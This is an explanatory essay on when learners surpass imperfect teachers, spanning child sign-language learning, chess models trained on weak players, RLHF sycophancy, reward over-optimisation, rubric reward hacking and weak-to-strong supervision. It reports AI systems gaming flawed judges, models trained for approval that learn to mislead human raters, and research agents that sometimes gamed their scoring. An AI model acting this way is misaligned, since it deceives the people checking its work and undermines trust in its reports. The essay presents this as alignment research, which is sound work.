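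Averaging out the errors does not guarantee that a student surpasses its teacher, because the student may be a weaker model. Lewis and Fu trained small networks to find the point a person in a video is looking at. They used the same 361,045 training examples throughout and changed only the source of the labels. With the picture's width and height each set to 1, a large specialist model called Gaze-LLE missed the human-marked point by 0.114 on average. The larger of two student networks missed by 0.187 after training on Gaze-LLE's labels and by 0.196 after training on human labels. Gaze-LLE's labels were easier to fit, which may explain why they worked better even though the students were tested against human labels. The advantage was no longer statistically significant once the students also received the position of the person's head.

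No student matched Gaze-LLE itself. The large number of examples also did not help when the labels repeated one mistake. In test cases where a general-purpose model's instructions included the position of somebody else's face, the model returned that position 93% of the time. Students trained on its labels did about as well as a rule that always picks the middle of the picture.

### Simon

In *When learners surpass their models*, Singleton and Newport (2004) studied a deaf child they called Simon, who learned American Sign Language only from his parents. Both parents were deaf, had learned the language after the age of 15, and made frequent mistakes in it. Its verbs of motion combine several parts, such as a handshape for the moving object and a movement for its path, and people who learn the language late often get these parts wrong. When Simon was seven, Singleton and Newport tested him,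 his parents, and eight children of native signers on these verbs.

*Statistical language learning* (Newport, 2016) reports that Simon's parents produced the forms correctly about 70–75% of the time, while Simon did so almost 90% of the time. On most of the forms, he did as well as the children of native signers. His parents' mistakes were inconsistent, so the correct form was usually the one he saw most often, and he used it more often than they did.

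When his parents' most common form was wrong, Simon used it even more often than they did. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014) reanalysed the results for single signs in a mathematical paper also called *When learners surpass their models*. For vehicles, Simon's parents often used a handshape that is wrong in American Sign Language. His father used it 67% of the time and his mother 47%, an average of 57%, while Simon used it 73% of the time. Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) point out in *Getting it right by getting it wrong* that this error is also good evidence that Simon was not learning from better signers.

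A learner can come to favor the right form even when its teachers use it less than half the time. Simon's parents signed "plane" correctly only 28% of the time on average, but he signed it correctly 67% of the time. Mandelshtam and Komarova explain that this is possible when the errors are spread over several wrong forms, each rarer than the right one.

Their model of the process is simple. For a choice between two forms, the learner's rate of using one of them can take the values 0, 1/L, 2/L and so on up to 1. Each time the learner sees a form, its rate goes up by one step, unless it is already at 1. If the teacher uses a form with probability ν, and λ = ν/(1 − ν), the learner's long-run rate is

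P = 1 + (1/L) × [(L + 1)/(λᴸ⁺¹ − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)].

With ten steps, the learner ends up using a form 92.5% of the time if the teacher uses it 70% of the time, and 74% of the time if the teacher uses it 57% of the time. The first figure is close to Simon's overall score, and the second is close to his rate for the vehicle handshape. Smaller steps bring the more common form closer to 100%, but the learner takes longer to get there. The model works the same way whether or not the more common form is correct.

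Simon is not the only case. *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* (Austin, Schuler and colleagues, 2022) describes a girl, Sarah, whose hearing mother produced the required motion forms only about 15% of the time and otherwise varied widely. At age ten, Sarah produced them 76% of the time.

### Children and adults with invented languages

Austin and colleagues tested the same tendency in the laboratory. Over five sessions, children and adults watched short films of puppets and heard sentences in an invented language. A meaningless word followed every noun. In one version, the word was "ka" 67% of the time and "po" 33%, or the reverse for some participants, and nothing in the sentence predicted which. The participants then described new films in the language.

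In one further version, the main word followed only 40% of nouns, a second word followed 20%, and ten others followed 4% each. In another version, each noun always took the same word, so the variation was entirely predictable.

| Main word in the input | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67%, unpredictable | 85.8% | not tested | 67.5% |
| 60%, unpredictable | 73.5% | 60.1% | 63.1% |
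| 40%, with eleven rarer words | 81.1% | 49.5% | 44.5% |
| 67%, fixed for each noun | 67.3% | not tested | 69.9% |

The adults reproduced the proportions they had heard, while the youngest children used the main word far more often than they had heard it. The children learned rarer words when each noun had its own, so they were not simply ignoring them. In the 60% version, they also rated the rarer word as acceptable, though they seldom used it. Each group had only 8 to 16 people.

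It isn't clear why young children do this more than adults. One common explanation is that children can remember less variation, but *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, a review, says this is hard to reconcile with experiments in which limited memory did not make learners more regular. The same habit may help new sign languages become regular as successive groups of children learn them. *From Seed to System* discusses this possibility for Nicaraguan Sign Language.

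A learner can become more consistent than its teachers without becoming more correct. In an earlier experiment by Hudson Kam and Newport, nearly all of the 30 children settled on some regular pattern, but only 12 settled on the main word. Others always left out the extra words or always used a rare one, and one child used a blend of two rare words. Adults did become regular when there were very many competing words.

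Matching the proportions in the input also produces more errors than always choosing the most common option. Hudson Kam and Newport give the example of two lights that flash in random order, one 70% of the time and the other 30%. Most adults asked to guess the next flash choose the more common light about 70% of the time, so they are right on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of guesses. If they chose it every time, they would be right on 70%.

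### Chess models trained on weak players

A language model can likewise match proportions or always give the most common answer, depending on a setting called the *temperature*, τ. Before drawing the next piece of text, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three chess moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 66%, 24% and 11%, and a temperature of 0.1 gives the most likely move more than 99%.

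Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved in *Transcendence* (2024) that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat its best teacher if all the teachers contribute equally to every kind of case. Such an imitator gives each move the average of the teachers' probabilities for it, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best teacher's. At a temperature near zero, the imitator instead plays the move with the highest average probability. This amounts to a vote among the teachers, and the imitator beats them all if the moves chosen by vote have a higher expected score than the best teacher's moves.

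They tested this with networks of 50 million parameters, trained on games from the website Lichess. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The networks learned to predict the text of each game character by character, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or any reward for winning. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three levels of strength.

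At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, higher than even their best teachers. At higher temperatures this advantage disappeared, as the proof predicts.

Lowering the temperature made a large difference in a few positions and little in most. It raised the estimated chance of winning from a position from 37.8% to 39.95% on average in 100 games by the network trained on the weakest players, and by more than 5 percentage points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder. If a player blunders on one move in twenty, only about 13% of 40-move games will be free of blunders. When players blunder in different ways, the vote leaves out nearly all the blunders.

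If most weak players fall into the same trap, however, the majority vote is for the losing move. A network at temperature 1 would sometimes avoid the trap by chance, but at a temperature near zero it plays the losing move every time, much as Simon made his parents' most common mistake more often than they did.

The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 may not be just random mistakes. In positions that came up often, the choice of moves was less varied in the data with the higher rating limits. That measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is new. The two successful networks also stopped at about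 1500, so a network of this size, working only from the text of games, might not be able to play much better whatever its data.

Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and do not think their result shows a model finding solutions beyond human experts. Each of the network's moves is one that its teachers would often have chosen, but none of them chose that well every time, so the network's whole game is better than any of them could reliably play.

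### Later work on learning from many teachers

Stronger teachers can still help a learner that averages out the mistakes of weak players. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a chess network of 210 million parameters on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated 1800 or above. In 200-game matches, it beat every other public model tested that had learned without rewards, preference judgements or search, including one with 13 times as many parameters. The models differed in both design and training data, so these wins don't show how much the stronger teachers contributed.

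Comparing two versions of Badanin's own network is more informative. Further training on games by players rated 2200 or above raised its rating from 1837 to 1890, though the extra training might have helped regardless of the players' strength. Badanin measured these ratings on Stockfish's scale, which is not equivalent to Lichess's, so they don't show whether the network became stronger than the players it learned from.

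In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same question using invented facts, so that they could control exactly what each teacher knew. They took a large network of facts about people, places and other things, and replaced all the names with fictional ones. Each simulated expert knew some of these facts and believed a random falsehood in place of each of the others. The researchers used the experts to generate 10 million short paragraphs, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on them.

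With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, it was right about as often as a single expert. The right answer can get the most votes even when only a fifth of the experts give it, because the others have many wrong answers to choose from. If 20 of the 100 experts name the right town and the other 80 spread their answers over dozens of wrong ones, the right town gets the most votes. But if 30 of those 80 name the same wrong town, the model learns their mistake.

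Abreu and colleagues think that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote will not always correct them. A learner may still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 70%. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field and 10% of the text about the other's, a model that imitates the text at temperature 1 scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that all teachers contribute equally to every kind of case.

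In a second set of experiments, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert only 1% or 10% of them. When there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own areas, the model became highly accurate. A model may also combine facts that no single expert had together, such as the town where somebody was born and the country that town is in.

Abreu and colleagues prove that a plain imitator of two teachers can beat both only if the teacher who is better on a question also tends to write more of the text about it. If the cryptographer in the example wrote most of the text about law, and the lawyer most of the text about codes, the model would score below 70%.

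## Systematic errors, which a learner inherits or exploits

Suppose volunteers label photographs of mushrooms, and one poisonous species looks like an edible one in poor light. The volunteers mislabel the poisonous species as the edible one 5% of the time in daylight and 60% of the time at dusk. Only a tenth of the photographs were taken at dusk, so about one label in ten is wrong overall. A crude learner that ignores the light pools all the labels and learns the right name, but a better learner that takes account of the light also learns the volunteers' mistake and calls the mushroom edible at dusk. More data makes this mistake more likely, since a learner that goes by the majority of dusk labels is wrong 68% of the time with five labels and 98% of the time with 101.

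People who rate AI systems' answers also make errors that don't cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two datasets leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

A learner that copies a flawed judge perfectly is wrong as often as the judge. A learner that tries to score well with that judge may do worse, because it looks for answers that the judge overrates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

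score = true quality + bias + noise.

Training can raise a learner's score by favoring outputs that the teaching signal consistently overrates, even while true quality falls. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Training can't exploit random errors in the signal this way.

### Training on human comparisons

The usual way to train a language model on human opinion is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula for turning scores into predictions is

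P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The reward model stands in for the raters because having people rate every answer would cost too much.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this procedure affects a bias in the raters. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They assumed unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so the result is not due to a shortage of data. Under these assumptions, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(kr) and rescales, where k is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities is smaller.

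For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time before training, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one in 55% of comparisons. By the formula above, the reward for agreeing is 0.2 higher than the reward for correcting. The trained model then agrees 54% of the time at k = 5, 76% at k = 10 and 96% at k = 20. A model that only copied the raters' choices would agree 55% of the time, so at k = 10 and k = 20 training amplifies the raters' slight preference.

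Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring response from larger and larger samples, agreement rose on those prompts but fell on the others, making the model more truthful where the reward model scored corrections higher.

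Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, subtracting 0.2 would hold agreement at 30%. But the penalty needs a detector that recognises both the false belief and the agreement, so it relies on information that the raters' choices did not contain. They derived this correction mathematically and did not train a model with it.

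### The over-optimisation curve

A reward model also makes mistakes when the raters make none. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of these mistakes by replacing the human raters with a large "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its error-free labels for pairs of answers. They then trained a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

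They measured how far the language model had moved using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over the trained model's answers, of ln(p_new/p_start), where p_new and p_start are the probabilities of the answer after and before training. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The starting model scores zero. The constant α measures how fast the true score rises at first, and β measures how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. The true score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its value there is βd. The values below are invented and all use α = 1.

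| Distance d | True score, β = 0.5 | True score, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 (peak) | 2.04 |
| 7.4 | 0 | 3.69 |
| 20.1 | −10.0 | 5.02 (peak) |

With β = 0.5, training helps until d = 2.7, and by d = 7.4 all of the gain is lost. Halving β moves the peak to d = 20 and makes it 3.7 times as high. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so a better signal raised the peak much as halving β does here. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

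The peak is a ceiling in the sense used here, because further training against the same reward model can't pass it. Its height depends on how well the reward model's scores track the truth far from the starting model. The formula has no term for how well the judge could write the answers itself.

Random error can't easily explain the downturn. Gao and colleagues considered a score equal to the true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. The expected true gain is then a fixed fraction of the apparent gain:

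Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. Training would improve the answers less than the scores suggest, but it would never make them worse. Since the gold score did fall, the reward models' errors must have been either more extreme than a bell curve allows or exploitable by training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

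A natural response is to collect new comparisons of the answers the model has learned to write, and retrain the reward model with them. These comparisons cover the answers that the old reward model may have misjudged. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller improvement. It also leaves the raters' own biases in place.

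### Results with current models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They treated the true quality of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they proved that the gain over the starting model is at most

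σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and K is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.5σ, and a million allow about 4.5σ. The limit keeps rising, so it isn't a fixed ceiling, but a thousand times as much data does not even double it. The formula also gives a rule for when to stop: K should grow roughly as ln(pM), because moving further than the comparisons support risks over-optimisation.

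They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly as √(ln M), as predicted, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels had no errors. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. The general pattern held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

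A more accurate judge may be a worse teacher. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Their standard of quality was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs of stories. On a fixed test, judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict matched this standard more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight settings, the models trained with reasoning judges wrote worse stories. One reasoning judge was a better teacher earlier in its own training, when it was 79.2% accurate, than later, when it was 82.3% accurate.

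The fixed test used stories by people, but during training the judge scores stories from a writer model that is changing in response to its verdicts. A judge's accuracy on the fixed test therefore does not show how bad its errors will be during training. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 as training continued. Making the judge larger generally helped, even when it was already larger than the writer.

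The reasoning judges were also trained differently from the others, so reasoning may not be the cause. The standard of quality is also doubtful. When its ratings peaked, one writer trained by a verdict-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line. Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, and it chose the story from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

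It's unclear whether a more capable learner exploits a judge faster. Gao and colleagues found that language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. Under Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge, the largest writer peaked at about step 130 and the next largest at about step 320. The two smallest were still near their best when the record ended at around step 460.

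### Convincing but wrong answers

All these experiments used a model as a substitute for the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead used questions with known answers and had people judge the results. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to check each computer program. The study used 250 questions for each task and compared the same model before and after training for approval. Raters didn't know which version had produced an answer.

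| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three, but the answers became more convincing. The raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although they spent at least as much time on the task.

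The set-up made this outcome more likely than it would be in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training program had cut the reading passages short. They estimate that this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In the programming task, the program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

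Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, so most of the improvement came from the passages. They did not repeat the study with human raters or re-run the other two set-ups.

Together, the two results suggest that approval can be a good training signal only when the judge can see what makes an answer right. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar effect in a different test. After RLHF, an evaluator gave more than 80% of answers the top rating, while vague, unverified and selectively true statements became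 more common.

### Critiques and debate

If a rater has three minutes for a long passage, another model could point out what the rater would miss. In a *critique*, a model lists the faults it finds in an answer. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend in a debate than to expose.

Rodriguez Dominguez, whose theorem on human supervision came up earlier, argues that signals from models can reduce noise but add no fundamentally new information about the target. This is true if the model knows only what the raters taught it. But a model that has read medical textbooks may know that a dose is dangerous when the rater doesn't. His formula for the total information includes a separate term for what a model adds, and that term need not be zero.

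Whether the information reaches the teaching signal depends on what the rater can check. The rater can test a critique's claim that a program fails on an empty list, or find a debater's quotation in the passage. The verdict then reflects a fact the rater would have missed. If the rater can't check the point, the critique is only another opinion, and the debate may go to whichever side argues better.

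Wen and colleagues cite two encouraging trials from 2024. In one, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques from language models help people catch bugs in model-written code. In the other, Khan and colleagues found that debates between more persuasive models lead to more truthful answers. The debate judges could not read the whole story either, but unlike the reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment, they had other sources of information. Wen and colleagues also note that most studies of such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that training for approval would be expected to produce.

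### Detailed rubrics

Another approach is to replace the judge's general impression with a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria for each prompt, such as whether a medical answer mentions a particular side effect. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Narrower questions should reduce noise, and a rubric written by an expert also adds information about what a good answer contains.

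Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions this way. They compared a weak judge, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 83% of the medical criteria, with a strong judge, which agreed on about 92%. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but that all three panel models rejected.

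With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but they were of the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

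Even training with the strong judge did not produce better medical answers overall. The panel of models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being accurate or leaving something out. The training therefore produced longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

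A better judge can't correct a fault in the rubric, because it only applies the rubric more faithfully. These results also depend on the panel's judgments, though its members agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

Developers can still use a second judge to notice when training has stopped helping. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the same answers with the training judge and a stronger model every 20 steps. If the training judge is always equally generous, the gap between the two scores stays constant, so a widening gap is the warning sign. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.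 Stopping training at the peak keeps the improvement already made but adds no information that would help the model improve further.

### Checks against reality

A check that does not depend on anyone's opinion can add the missing information directly. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often.

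But a check adds information only about what it covers. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward during training came from running the programs, without any rater's opinion. But it used only the two simplest of each problem's tests, which averaged 34. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate their raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own. Training on it produced programs that were more likely to pass the raters' tests but hardly more likely to be correct.

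## Strong learners with weak supervisors

A learner that already knows a subject can use a flawed signal to find out which question to answer, and then answer from its own knowledge. Suppose volunteers have sorted mushroom photographs into two piles, and nobody tells a botanist what the piles mean. After a few dozen photographs, she realises that one pile is for poisonous species, even though some photographs are misplaced. She can then sort the rest better than the volunteers did.

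A learner who already knows mushrooms needs little information to work out which distinction the labels mark. If she can think of 1,000 equally likely ways to divide mushrooms in two, picking out the right one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A label that is wrong at random one time in five carries at most 0.28 bits, so she would need at least 36 labels. Someone who knew nothing about mushrooms would need far more labels to learn to recognise the species.

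Her knowledge could also mislead her. If she knows the volunteers well, she could sort the mushrooms by whether a volunteer would call them poisonous, which fits the labels better than sorting them by whether they are poisonous.

### Small models supervising large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether language models can use a weak signal as the botanist does. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used small models to stand in for the people. The experiment had three steps:

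1. They took a small pretrained model, trained it further on the true answers to a task, and had it label new examples. This model was the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on true answers, to measure how well it could do the task with a good signal.

They called the third score the "strong ceiling". It is a reference point and not a ceiling in the sense used so far, since a better method might beat it. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the student's position between the two other scores:

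PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 80% and the model trained on true answers 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (80 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.67. Any value above zero means the student has surpassed its supervisor, which is called *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the margins varied widely.

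| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; over 40% in some pairs of similar size | Going through models of intermediate size |
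| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers: roughly 10–20 points more |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less on the chess puzzles. Training on labels from very weak supervisors left some large students worse at the puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training. Burns and colleagues could not explain why the results for chatbot preferences were so much worse than those for language questions. The preference task matters most for current practice because developers use it to train reward models.

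The confidence term rewards the student for trusting its own view. On a yes-or-no question, let w be the supervisor's probability of "yes", and let h be the student's own current answer, rounded to 1 or 0. Training then pulls the student towards

(1 − α)w + αh,

where α rises from 0 to as much as 0.75 during the first fifth of training. Suppose α is 0.75 and the supervisor puts "yes" at 0.7. A student that leans towards "yes" gets a target of 0.925. One that leans towards "no" gets a target of 0.175, so training strengthens its disagreement with the supervisor.

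This only works if the student's own predictions are better than the supervisor's labels, and the term slightly worsened the results of students not much larger than their supervisors. It also used a fact the supervisor did not supply, which is that about half the answers were "yes". Burns and colleagues had balanced the tasks this way and set the rounding cut-off to match.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

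A student that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. Plain training with unlimited data should produce such a student, so the gains depended on the student fitting the labels imperfectly.

Students did learn some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no task, a perfect student would agree with it 60% of the time. Higher agreement means the student has learned some of the errors, and Burns and colleagues found that this usually happened with plain training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the true answers.

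Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting a smaller model's mistakes. This may not hold for human supervisors. A model pretrained on human text is very good at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong, so "what a person would answer" may be the easiest pattern for it to learn from human labels.

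Theoretical work has found the same rise and fall in simpler systems. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small image network that learns from a simpler one. With plenty of data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could undo this gain. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments with language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

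### Better methods, some of them found by AI agents

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A student with 4 billion parameters had to learn from a supervisor with 0.5 billion how to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in all, at a cost of about $18,000. They reached 0.97, so the student did almost as well as if it had trained on true answers.

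Several of the agents' methods used the student's own knowledge to grade the supervisor's labels. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how reliable the supervisor was on each kind of example and combined its label with the student's view by Bayes' rule. Suppose the untrained student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, while the supervisor picks B and is right 60% of the time on such examples. The probability of A is then

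0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73,

and the student trains on that figure instead of the supervisor's verdict. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, relied mainly on labels that matched a pattern inside the student. It then trained the student to keep its preference when the two answers swapped places.

The figure of 0.97 overstates what weak labels alone can do. The agents could submit predictions for scoring against the true answers any number of times, and they sometimes gamed the scoring. The search for a method therefore used thousands of true labels, even though each student was trained only on weak ones.

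Other tasks are a better test of the methods. The best method also worked for checking mathematics and computer programs. A second worked for mathematics but failed on programs, where the student's own first guesses were much worse. When the researchers tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it added half a point, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences on that data were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers suspect a better way of asking for them would have helped.

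Other recent methods differ in what they take from the weak model. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, which of its labels are correct, and gives the student only those. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, but this stopped helping once 70–80% of the labels were right. With the *Trust Functions* filter, the transfer was nearly lossless, and each student could supervise a larger one.

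*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares two small models, one better at the task than the other, and pushes the large student in the direction of the difference instead of having it copy a weak model. Similarly, a piano teacher with stiff fingers can play a phrase badly and then less badly, so that the pupil hears what to change.

### Training without outside labels

If a weak signal only has to point to a task that the model already understands, a description of the task may be enough. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model make up its own labels and then train on them. Their method searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

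α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions.

P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to each label after reading the others. The model can predict each label from the rest only if the labels follow a pattern it recognises, such as marking correct sums as true and incorrect ones as false. Marking everything true would also make the labels easy to predict, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to one question. The search starts from about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and mostly keeps changes that raise the score.

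Models trained on these labels did nearly as well as models trained on true ones. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, and 90.9% against 92.0% at recognising common misconceptions. At judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless, the method reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from individual people.

One test used a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to say which the man wrote. Five people were right about 60% of the time on 100 pairs. The model reached 80% without outside labels, about the same as with true labels. Examples labelled by those five people did not bring out the model's full ability.

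Wen, Ankner and colleagues also compared their model's own labels with equally accurate ones that contained random mistakes. The random mistakes led to worse results, and accuracy can't explain the difference. The model's own mistakes may have done less harm because they fitted its understanding of the task.

The method can't teach the model a preference that the model has no reason to guess. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Its judgments were no more accurate than chance. A few labelled examples would have given it the missing information.

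The model may also settle on the wrong pattern. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several label-free methods on politicians' statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the prompt asked which were true. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples were of one kind or when some questions had no right answer, and none was reliable on any of these problems.

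One possible remedy is for people to label only the easy cases, which they can get right. Canavan and colleagues found that combining such labels with label-free methods helped only partly. Burns and colleagues had earlier trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models often improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

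### Which errors reach the student

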